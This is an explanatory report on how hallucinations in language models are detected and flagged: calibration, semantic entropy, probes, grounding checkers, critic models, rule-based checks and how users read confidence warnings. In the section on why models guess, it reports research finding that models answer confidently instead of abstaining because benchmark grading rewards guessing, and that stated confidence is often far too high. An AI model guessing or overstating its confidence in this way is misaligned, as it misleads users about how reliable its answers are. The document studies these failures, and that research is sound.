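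A model can be good at a task and still be poorly calibrated. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13, but Gemini 3, the second-best model at the task, had an error of 0.27. Many models were least reliable at their highest level of confidence, where a user would be least likely to check. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with a calibration gap of under 0.01 at that level.

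### Recalibrating a score

A developer can correct misleading confidence scores without changing the model. The developer tests the model on a held-out set, which is a set of questions with known answers that weren't used to build the system, and measures how often the answers at each score are right. The measured figure then replaces the score. For example, if the model is right on 83% of the held-out answers it scores at "98%", the product can show "83%".

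With fewer examples, it is common to fit a smooth curve. One standard choice is

calibrated confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

where *s* is the original score and the developer chooses *a* and *b* to fit the held-out results. This works for token probabilities and semantic entropy as well as for percentages, so it can turn an entropy of 1.28 into an estimated chance of being right. A second held-out set then shows whether the correction works on new questions.

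Recalibration corrects the numbers but doesn't make the flags better at finding errors. A curve like this keeps the answers in the same order (or exactly reverses it), so a score that ranks right and wrong answers poorly will still rank them poorly.

The correction also depends on the questions in the held-out set. Sadi and colleagues found that 57% of answers to specialist questions were wrong, compared with 34% for general ones. If the held-out set contained only general questions, the corrected score would probably be too high on specialist ones.

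Retraining a model can improve how well its confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that rewards justified confidence and penalises confident errors. After this training, most of the model's errors came with low confidence, and its reasoning was no less accurate.

### What access do these signals need?

A developer can use token probabilities only if the provider returns them. OpenAI did not return them for GPT-4 when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so the team had to use the counting version of semantic entropy. OpenAI had made the probabilities available by the time the paper came out. When Sadi and colleagues used the Ollama cloud service in May 2026, the log-probability fields came back empty on every call. A developer should therefore send a test request before building a flag that depends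 on these fields.

Even a service that returns probabilities may give them for only the few most likely tokens, which allows only an approximate entropy calculation. Some versions of semantic entropy also need probabilities. The one in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, uses the log-probability of every sampled answer. The version that counts answers with the same meaning needs only their text, but the model still has to generate several answers to each question.

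Stated confidence can also be read from the model's text output alone. Someone using an ordinary chatbot can ask for a percentage, or ask the same question in several new chats and compare the answers by eye.

### Why models guess

Models could avoid many errors by answering "I don't know", but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that both stages of training encourage them to guess.

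In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it. The model can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but there is no pattern from which to work out a stranger's birthday. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate on facts like birthdays should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data has no errors.

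Later training could teach the model to abstain, but the usual tests discourage abstaining. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way.

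"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, while a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. With a target of 75%, the deduction is three points. A model that is 60% likely to be right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), so it should abstain. If it were 80% likely to be right, it would gain 0.2 points on average and should answer.

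*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

Other researchers accept the point about grading but dispute how much it explains. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that models also learn to sound confident because the people who rate their answers during training often prefer confident ones. It also holds that some hallucination is unavoidable, whereas OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that it is not, because a model can abstain. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a useful model. The OpenAI paper points out that a program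 would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed list and a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know", but few people would want it as a chatbot.

The results from Sadi and colleagues only partly fit the theory that models guess because tests reward it. When a key detail was missing, their models usually guessed, but they asked for clarification a third of the time, more often than a model trying only to maximize its test score would. Showing that a test rewards guessing also does not establish how much of a model's guessing comes from the test.

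Kalai and colleagues also tried a consistency check on four leading models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The published scores imply that wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro fell from 28% of questions to 9%. Right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would have ranked the model lower with the check, even though it made fewer errors. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the check improved the score at every penalty they tried. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was three points or more, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. The researchers acknowledge that real users rarely state how serious a mistake would be.

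### Errors that a model repeats

The check worked less well for Claude Opus 4.5, reducing its wrong answers only from 30% of questions to 20%. The remaining errors presumably got through because the model gave matching wrong answers. A common misconception in the training data or an outdated fact can produce such errors, and Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy is not meant to catch them.

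*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as self-consistent if the model's standard answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. In its tests on science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.88 for detecting errors that varied across samples and 0.46 for self-consistent ones, slightly worse than guessing. The second result almost follows from the definition, because entropy is zero when every sample agrees, and no correct answer can have lower entropy.

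The other signals also did badly, though they had no such built-in disadvantage. The AUC of token probability fell from 0.82 to 0.63, and that of P(True) from 0.76 to 0.63. Combining the signals may therefore help less than it seems, since the same errors can receive high confidence scores on all of them.

As models improve, their own uncertainty may not reveal a larger share of their remaining errors. Tan and colleagues tested nine models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger models made far fewer errors that varied across repeated answers to the same question, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

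A rule can sometimes catch these errors easily. Many of the invented package names that Spracklen and colleagues found reappeared in every repeat attempt, so they would have low semantic entropy, but a registry lookup would flag them.

Where no registry exists, a different model may help detect errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors.

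## What can separately trained detectors catch, and how do they compare with rules?

A detector trained on examples of past errors can catch some mistakes that no rule covers and that the answering model would repeat every time. The main kinds are probes, which read a language model's internal activations; grounding checkers, which compare an answer with a source; and critic models, which review another model's answer. These detectors cover more kinds of error than a lookup, but they flag many correct statements, and a flagging threshold that suits one set of answers often fails on another.

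### How a probe works

For each token a language model processes, every layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that uses those numbers to detect signs that the text is false. Obeso and colleagues built their probe in four steps.

1. Collect answers. They gave five open-weight models thousands of prompts that tend to produce long answers full of names, dates and citations.
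2. Label the answers. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, picked out each of these items and marked it as supported, not supported or impossible to settle. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinations.
3. Train the classifier. It learned weights that give high scores to tokens in hallucinated items and low scores to other tokens.
4. Score new text. The probe scores each token as the model writes it, so a product could flag a name before the sentence ends.

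The score for a token is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *b*))

where **h** is the token's hidden state near the end of the model's layers, **w** is the list of learned weights and *b* is a learned constant. To get **w**·**h**, the program multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. If **w**·**h** + *b* is 2, the score is 0.88, and if it is −2, the score is 0.12. Each item takes the highest score among its tokens, so a date whose tokens score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 gets 0.8.

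This simple version is a linear probe. Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inside the language model itself. On long factual answers from Llama 3.3 70B, both did much better than semantic entropy:

| Method | AUC | Recall at a 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

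The results were almost the same on medical questions from a benchmark the researchers had kept out of training (AUCs of 0.87 and 0.91). The probes also detected wrong answers to math problems (AUCs of 0.86 and 0.88), although their training labels concerned names, dates and similar items.

Adapters can change what the model writes. In Llama 3.1 8B, they lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding a training penalty for departing from the original model's output raised the score to 71.2% and hardly changed the probe's AUC.

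### How far can the probe results be trusted?

Claude's labels contain many mistakes. To measure them, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in 100 passages based on Wikipedia and ran the labelling step on the altered passages. Claude caught 80.6% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. At those rates, if one item in five were wrong, about 44% of the items labelled "hallucinated" would be correct.

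The test labels came from the same process, so the AUC of 0.90 measures how well the probe agrees with Claude, and only indirectly how well it finds errors. Random mistakes in the labels would make the probe look worse, but mistakes the probe had learned to copy would make it look better. When a larger model, Claude Opus 4, labeled some of the test answers, the AUC rose by only about 0.01. That is mildly reassuring, though two Claude models may well make the same mistakes.

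Obeso and colleagues say that their method does not reliably identify false relations between real things, and that many factual errors are of this kind. For example, the National Academy of Sciences exists, so any error in the phrase "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" is in the claim as a whole. Claude sometimes labelled such phrases in full, which gave the probe some examples to learn from. The researchers also did not train the probes to find contradictions with a document the user supplied.

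In another experiment, Obeso and colleagues stopped the model and made it abstain whenever a probe scored a token above 0.5. Judging from the published figures, Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers on the short factual questions of SimpleQA fell from 55% of questions to 9%, while its right answers fell from 21% to 10%. They concluded that the probes were not reliable enough for production use.

### Later studies of probes

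In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network. On long answers from Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95. But recall at a 10% false-alarm rate rose only from 69% to 70%, so a product operating at that rate would hardly benefit.

Their results call for caution for two other reasons. The results table repeats the AUC figures in the accuracy column, which suggests a mistake. Their linear probe scored 0.90, whereas the one Obeso and colleagues trained for the same model scored 0.84 on its long answers. That difference is larger than the gain from the neural network.

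*Features as Rewards* uses one probe to find where a name or other item begins and ends, and another to classify whether it is hallucinated. Two more probes score the model's attempts to correct or retract the error, so the technique helps train the model as well as flag its output.

A less favourable result comes from Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*. They tested linear probes on 500 trivia questions with seven models of up to 7 billion parameters. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, a score based on token probabilities detected wrong answers better than the probe did, by between 0.02 and 0.10 in AUC. (The abstract gives a largest gap of 0.157, which does not match the paper's own table.)

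This was not a replication of the study by Obeso and colleagues, who used larger models, many more training examples and mostly long answers. But the two studies agree on short answers from small models. On trivia questions with Llama 3.1 8B, Obeso and colleagues found an AUC of 0.94 for token entropy and 0.92 for the linear probe. On long factual answers from the same model, the probe scored 0.85 and the best uncertainty measure 0.76. A developer whose product gives short answers might therefore start with token probabilities, if the provider returns them.

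Unlike token probabilities, a probe can also produce a score before the model writes its first word. But Roy and colleagues found that scores produced this early had AUCs of only 0.66 for Pythia 1.4B and 0.63 for Qwen2.5 7B.

### Reading someone else's model

Outsiders cannot read the hidden states of a closed model such as ChatGPT, but they can pass its finished answer through an open model and probe that model's hidden states. When Obeso and colleagues tested probes on text from other models, the AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUC on text from the probe's own model.

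All the probes did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest this may be because a larger model's text includes true facts that the probed model has not learned. If so, better AI could make detection harder both by making errors rarer and by making the detector's ranking of right and wrong statements less accurate.

*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) also probes a second model, and marks the wrong stretches of text. Its tests used answers from models with 1.1 billion to about 7 billion parameters. In one test set, 59% of the tokens belonged to hallucinations, so a developer could learn little from the precision measured there about a product whose answers are mostly right.

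### Grounding checkers

Many products fetch documents relevant to a question and give them to the model with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This can prevent many errors. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026), Gemma 4 26B hallucinated on 85% of 2,318 questions without evidence and on 13% with it. A grounding checker looks for the errors that remain.

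1. Combine the texts. The checker receives the source passages and the answer, usually with the question.
2. Compare. Depending on its design, it scores the whole answer, each claim or each token for how likely it is to lack support in the source.
3. Combine the scores. If a product needs one score for the answer, it can take the highest score among the parts.
4. Flag. The product marks any part, or any answer, that scores above the threshold.

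Suppose the source says a library opens at nine on weekdays, but the answer says it opens at nine every day. A token-level checker should mark "every day". A rule that looked only for matching words and numbers could easily pass the sentence, because "library", "opens" and "nine" all appear in the source.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, compared several detectors on the same 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked the unsupported passages. About 35% of the answers contained at least one such passage. The detectors included MiniCheck, a model trained to judge whether a source supports a statement, and LettuceDetect, which scores each token. The researchers also asked an ordinary language model whether any part of the answer lacked support, and trained a linear probe on the hidden states of a model that read the source, question and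 answer.

They reported AUC and F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). It is high only when both are high.

| Detector | AUC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, asked directly | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| LettuceDetect (large version) | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.89 | 0.76 |

The probe ranked the answers best, but LettuceDetect produced better flags at the standard threshold. Averaging their scores raised the AUC to 0.92 and the F1 to 0.82. Rathmayr and colleagues do not claim a record, because RAG-HAT, a 2024 detector, already had a reported F1 of 0.84 on this benchmark.

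Probing a model worked much better than asking the same model directly. When asked, the 3B model almost never said that anything was unsupported, which is why its F1 was so low. The largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, reached an AUC of 0.73 when asked and 0.89 when probed. But the researchers used the same prompt for every model, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

### When grounding checkers fail

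Summaries were the hardest task for LettuceDetect, with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.90 for text written from structured data. The probe did better on summaries (0.84), but this advantage did not carry over to another benchmark, HaluEval, where probes that Rathmayr and colleagues trained on RAGTruth scored between 0.64 and 0.70 on summaries. Those probes did better on HaluEval's question-answering examples (0.84 to 0.94), so a good result on one task does not guarantee one on another.

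A detector's threshold can fail even when its ranking holds up. The 14B probe's F1 fell to about 0.40 on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, only about 10% of which contained unsupported text. Much of the drop probably comes from this lower base rate, which reduces precision. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* describes a similar problem with detectors that read a model's internal signals. On Gemma, the version with the best AUC lost much of its F1 because its threshold did not suit other sets of questions. Another detector caught no errors on one set, giving it an F1 of zero, which the paper also attributes to the threshold.

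A change of subject can reduce a detector's performance just as much. LettuceDetect's F1 works out to 0.47 on the legal chatbot in *HalluDetect*, far below its 0.79 on RAGTruth, because it flagged harmless remarks that no source supported.

Any grounding checker is limited because it tests whether the source supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. It will pass an answer that faithfully repeats an outdated source. If an answer adds a true fact that the source lacks, a checker that works as intended will flag it.

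### Critic models

A critic model relies on its own knowledge and reasoning and needs no source, so it can look for a mistake in a proof or calculation that no document covers. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Give the critic the question and the answer.
2. Ask it to quote the passages that are wrong.
3. Match each quotation to the exact words of the answer, since critics often paraphrase.
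4. Flag the matching words.

In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested critics on GPT-4o-mini's solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks. They also used four critics to label training data for small detectors called TokenHD, which score every token without writing a critique. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the benchmarks. F1 measures how well each model marked the wrong tokens in faulty solutions, and the last column gives the share of tokens in correct solutions that it wrongly marked.

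| Model | F1 on faulty solutions | Tokens marked in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47–0.56 | 0–3% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.51–0.56 | 0–1% |
| o4-mini | 0.68–0.76 | under 1% |
| TokenHD, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.61–0.65 | 5–11% |
| TokenHD, 8 billion parameters | 0.64–0.69 | 1–4% |

The smallest TokenHD model scored no more than 0.10 before training. After training, it did better on faulty solutions than three of the four critics that had labelled its training data, including GPT-4.1. But it also marked many more tokens in correct solutions, and a student checking their homework might find these false alarms more annoying than an occasional missed error.

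GPT-5 and o3 produced the labels used as correct answers, so their own scores (0.79 to 0.88) are inflated, and errors that both models missed would go undetected. Human raters gave the mathematics labels an average quality score of 4.63 out of 5.

In this test, the general-purpose critics rarely flagged a correct solution. Their low scores came mainly from faulty solutions, where they missed the incorrect tokens or marked others instead. On citations, the pattern can be the reverse, with many false alarms, as in the *CiteAudit* tests. A strong model may not be a good critic of every kind of text, so developers need to test it on the kind their product will produce.

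Asking a model to criticise its own answer works poorly on long text. When Obeso and colleagues quoted sentences from a model's answer and asked the model whether each contained a hallucination, the AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 for trivia but 0.58 to 0.68 for long answers. Training the models for this task helped only slightly.

### Rules and learned detectors on the same data

There is little direct evidence on whether learned detectors or rules do better. The main comparisons by Obeso, Rathmayr, Min and their colleagues all test learned signals against other learned signals, and none includes a lookup or another hand-written check designed for the same errors. Badalova and Mayr's test of five citation checkers comes closer, but some of those tools combine rules with an LLM, and the totals do not show which part caught each bad reference.

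One result from Rathmayr and colleagues amounts to a small comparison between a rule and a trained detector. To check whether their probe was merely responding to long answers, they ranked the RAGTruth answers by length alone. This ranking had an AUC of 0.66, the same as MiniCheck's, so a rule that flagged long answers would have ranked this collection as well as a model built for the purpose.

Length worked mainly because it varied with the task and the model. Among summaries alone, its AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. The probe still had an AUC of 0.88 when the researchers compared only answers of similar length, so it was detecting something more useful than length. The result is a good reason to try a simple rule before training a detector.

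### Rules learned from a classifier's errors

A person can also list possible warning signs and let a program choose which to use. In *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025) describe such a method for classifiers, models that assign labels to things such as images.

Their example is a model that labels a photograph of a car with its make and country. A rule might say that if the model answers "Toyota" and also "US", then "Toyota" is an error. In general, a rule has the form

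error ← the model predicts Toyota AND (condition 1 OR condition 2 OR …)

The conditions can come from expert knowledge, the model's other labels or a second model. According to *Metal Price Spike Prediction via a Neurosymbolic Ensemble Approach* (2024), the program looks for the set of conditions that most improves the classifier's precision on that label while keeping the loss of recall below a fixed limit.

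Shakarian and colleagues prove how much precision a condition adds if the system discards the predictions it flags:

change in precision = *K* × (*q* − *e*)

Here *e* is the share of all "Toyota" predictions that are wrong, *q* is the share that are wrong when the condition holds, and *K* is the number of flagged predictions divided by the number of unflagged ones. Suppose the model predicts "Toyota" 100 times and is wrong 20 times. The condition flags 20 of these predictions, of which 10 are wrong. Then *K* is 20/80, and the gain is 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.2), or 7.5 percentage points. Of the 80 predictions left, 70 are right, so precision rises from 80% to 87.5%, but the system has also discarded 10 correct predictions.

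For flags, *e* is the base rate and *q* is the flag's precision. The formula shows that a condition helps only if its precision is higher than the base rate. A fixed disclaimer applies to every output, so its precision equals the base rate and it can never help.

Finding an error is easier than correcting it. If the system changed all 20 flagged labels to "Dodge" and only six of the cars were Dodges, it would gain six correct labels and lose ten. *Position* (2026), which argues for AI systems that monitor their own reasoning, cites this work to warn that accurate error detection can lead to worse overall performance. Roy and colleagues had a similar problem with language models. They altered hidden states along the direction their probes had identified, but corrected no wrong answers in 42 combinations of model and alteration strength. A flag avoids this problem by leaving the correction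 to the user, if the user can make it.

*Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (2023) applied learned rules to a model that identifies types of movement from tracking data. On types missing from the training data, it reports an accuracy gain of 8.51% over the best earlier model. Rules might be expected to help there because, as Shakarian and colleagues argue, some conditions, such as two contradictory labels, should still indicate an error when the data changes. A threshold on a learned score has no such logical basis, which may partly explain why thresholds transfer so badly.

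The studies that Shakarian and colleagues review cover images, movement and time series, not text from LLMs. They measure how much the rules improve a classifier, but not whether the rules would be better than a probe at finding the same errors. A chatbot developer could adapt the idea by listing conditions such as "the answer cites a page number" or "the question is about medicine" and having a program learn from past errors which ones should trigger a warning.

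### One answer with five errors

An invented example shows how differently the methods would treat the same text. A teacher gives a chatbot a note saying that a planetarium trip is on 14 May and that the coach costs £240, the tickets £180 and the lunches £95. She asks for a short letter to parents with some facts about Saturn. The chatbot writes:

> The trip is on 15 May and will cost £505 in total. Saturn has 82 known moons, and Galileo discovered the largest, Titan. To find out more, see Marlow and Finch, "Teaching the Ringed Planet", *Journal of Planetary Education* (2018).

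The note gives a different date, and the costs add up to £515. Saturn had 82 known moons in 2019, but by 2025 astronomers had confirmed more than 270. Christiaan Huygens discovered Titan. The article is invented.

Suppose the lookup searches a publication database, the computed check adds up the costs in the note, and the grounding checker has only the note as its source. The probe resembles the one Obeso and colleagues built. The expected results below are the author's reasoning, not measurements.

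| Error | Lookup | Computed check | Semantic entropy | Probe | Grounding checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented article | Catches | Misses | Probably catches | Probably catches | Flags, but would also flag a real article |
| Galileo and Titan | Misses | Misses | Uncertain | Uncertain | Flags, but would also flag Huygens |
| 15 May | Misses | Misses | Probably misses | Uncertain | Catches |
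| £505 | Misses | Catches | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| 82 moons | Misses | Misses | Probably misses | Probably misses | Flags, but would also flag the current number |

The lookup and the computed check each catch one error and would seldom flag a correct letter. Neither can detect the other three errors.

Semantic entropy depends on how much the meaning of the chatbot's answers varies when it is asked the same question again. It would probably name different authors each time it invented an article, so the entropy would be high. The wrong date is more likely to be a single slip, so nearly all the new answers would say 14 May and the letter would carry no flag. The outdated number of moons could also go unflagged, because the model may repeat it every time.

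The probe is most likely to catch the invented article, because its training examples included made-up citations. The sentence about Galileo and Titan states a false relation between two real things, which probes detect less reliably. It is harder to predict whether the probe would catch the wrong total. The probes did well on mathematics, but those tests scored whole solutions, and this error is one number in a letter.

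The grounding checker should catch the wrong date, but it may not add up the costs. It would also flag all the astronomy, true or false, because the note never mentions Saturn. If it had a current encyclopedia article on Saturn as a second source, it could catch the errors about Titan and the number of moons, and should no longer flag the correct versions.

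## How do people interpret the warnings?

People tend to doubt an answer more when it comes with a warning, but they disagree about what the warning means. One person takes "85% confident" as the chance that the answer is right, another as a sign that the AI has already checked it. Such displays changed people's first impressions only slightly in the largest experiment on them. People also judge an answer by its length and tone, which can mislead them.

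### Do people notice a familiar warning?

A fixed disclaimer can make people more careful only if they read it, and a regular chatbot user may have seen the same line hundreds of times. Research on computer security suggests they will stop paying attention. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of risk notices for chatbots, cites evidence that people pay less attention to security warnings, and follow them less often, the more they see them. According to research cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), varying a warning's appearance can slow this decline.

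There is much less evidence about AI disclaimers themselves. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) collected ratings from 52 people but did not measure whether they noticed the disclaimers, and it recommends eye-tracking for future studies. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) tracked readers' eyes, but it studied disclosures of AI's role in news articles, not warnings about errors. The notices in *Safety Nudges* were visible for only about a week, which is too short to show how people respond to a notice they see for years.

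Asking people whether they remember a notice is easier than tracking their eyes, but some will say they remember one that never appeared. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it, and 97.8% of them said they remembered the label, as did 29.5% of a group that had seen no label.

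If people who miss a label claim to remember it at that same rate, the share who really noticed it is

(recall − false recall) / (1 − false recall)

For this prominent label, the correction hardly matters, as the result is still 97%. But if half of a chatbot's users said they remembered a disclaimer in small print, the corrected share who had noticed it would be only 29%.

People who saw the label found the chatbot about as manipulative as those who did not, probably because nearly everyone in both groups already knew they were talking to an AI. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions to persuade them, people rated it 0.6 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale.

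A warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" may also tell people little they don't already know. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and found that 82% of those who used LLMs already knew about hallucinations. The researchers recruited partly through their university, so the general public may be less aware of them.

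A notice is harder to miss if people must click to acknowledge it. However, in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), such pop-ups had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's text.

### Four meanings of "85% confident"

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) combined interviews, a survey and an experiment in *When Should I Trust This?*. They first interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly, and showed them designs for a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. Some designs had a "high" or "low" confidence label, and others had a percentage (85% or 30%).

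All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was. But between them they gave "confidence" at least four meanings:

- the chance that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is right
- how closely the answer follows its source
- a sign that the AI has already checked the answer

Several people switched between interpretations during a single interview. One said that if the chatbot was very confident, it must have "double-checked", so she would not need to.

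These readings call for different responses. Suppose an answer contains 20 statements and is marked "85% confident". If 85% is the chance that the whole answer is right, about 85 of every 100 such answers contain no errors. If it is the share of statements that are right, this answer contains three errors, and the reader should look for them. If it is the share of statements that follow a source, 17 do, but the source could be wrong. A reader who thinks the AI has already checked the answer may not look for errors at all.

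Any of the first three readings could be correct, depending on the product. A recalibrated confidence score estimates the chance that the answer is right, a grounding checker measures how well a source supports it, and a detector that scores each claim could report the share that passed. Someone who has learned what the number means in one product may therefore misread it in another. The fourth reading is wrong for a score based on token probabilities, because computing that score involves no checking. It would be closer to the truth for a database lookup, but only for the detail the lookup covers.

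### Wanting a confidence rating and asking for one

Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 77% for legal matters and 59% for everyday questions such as recipes.

Asking the AI for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots were the two least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online, read the AI's sources or looked at what others had said about the topic. They may want automatic warnings but see little point in asking for one. That would be reasonable, since a model's stated confidence can be far too high, as it was for GPT-5.6 Sol.

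The survey may overstate how often people check answers. Almost 95% of respondents said they did so at least some of the time, but Ryser and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than one in three users did so regularly.

### First impressions of a flagged answer

For the experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults one screenshot each. In it, a chatbot answered a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. It came with one of these displays or with none:

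- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- source icons
- source icons and a sentence expressing high or low confidence

Participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated their trust and overall impression again. The table gives some of the statistically significant differences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual ratings). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

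| Higher-rated group | Lower-rated group | Rating | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Percentage | Trust | 0.13 |
| Source icons | Percentage | Trust | 0.16 |
| Label | Bubble | Overall impression | 0.13 |
| Source icons | Bubble | Overall impression | 0.20 |
| Source icons and sentence | Bubble | Enough information to judge accuracy | 0.14 |
| Gardening | Medicine | Trust | 0.25 |
| Mathematics | Medicine | Trust | 0.15 |
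| Told answer was right | Told answer was wrong | Trust, after the reveal | 1.9 |

The choice of display made little difference. No two displays differed significantly in perceived accuracy, and on several measures people who saw a display gave about the same ratings as people who saw none.

The level of confidence had a clearer effect. People who saw a confidence display gave answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 when it showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so a high-confidence display raised the rating about as much as being right did. The researchers showed both confidence levels with both right and wrong answers and found no sign that the effect differed between them, so high confidence made wrong answers more believable too.

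The displays contained no information about which answers were right, so this design shows how people read a display but not whether an accurate one would help them find errors.

Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer had a significant effect on their trust or overall impression. This is unsurprising, since they no longer needed the display to judge the answer. However, a wrong answer reduced trust more when it had come with high confidence.

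People trusted the medical answers least. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence displays also had less influence on medical questions, but the evidence is weak. In their test, the effect of confidence on perceived accuracy did not vary significantly by topic. Every medical answer also told the reader to consult a healthcare professional, which may have lowered the ratings. People may also already be warier of medical answers. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 11% of users said without prompting that they trusted answers less when more was at stake. If that caution is common, a topic trigger for medicine would often warn people who were already careful.

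The experiment measured ratings rather than decisions, and each person saw only one example. After seeing a hundred answers, a user might learn what "85%" means in practice or stop looking at it.

### What readers infer from the answer itself

Without any flag, people have to judge an answer from its text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared those judgements with the model's confidence, measured from its token probabilities. They tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and a version of GPT-4o on trivia. Participants read the model's answer and explanation, but not its confidence score, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

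They generally overestimated it. They were also much worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones, as these AUCs show:

| Model and task | Model's confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but readers received little of it. People who thought they knew a subject well did no better than others.

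In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers told the models to say they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". They also varied the length of the explanations, from a full explanation to a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

Readers understood the order of the three phrases and adjusted their estimates to match. But longer explanations made them more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the analysis favoured no real difference. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly reports that explanations raised participants' confidence but not their accuracy, which was 49.8% before they saw an explanation and 48.8% after.

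Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. In the experiment, different people had seen the same question with different phrases, regardless of the model's confidence. The researchers kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's confidence. For example, if the model had low confidence, they kept ratings from people who had read "not sure" and dropped ratings from people who had read "sure". In the remaining ratings, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones than in the first experiment.

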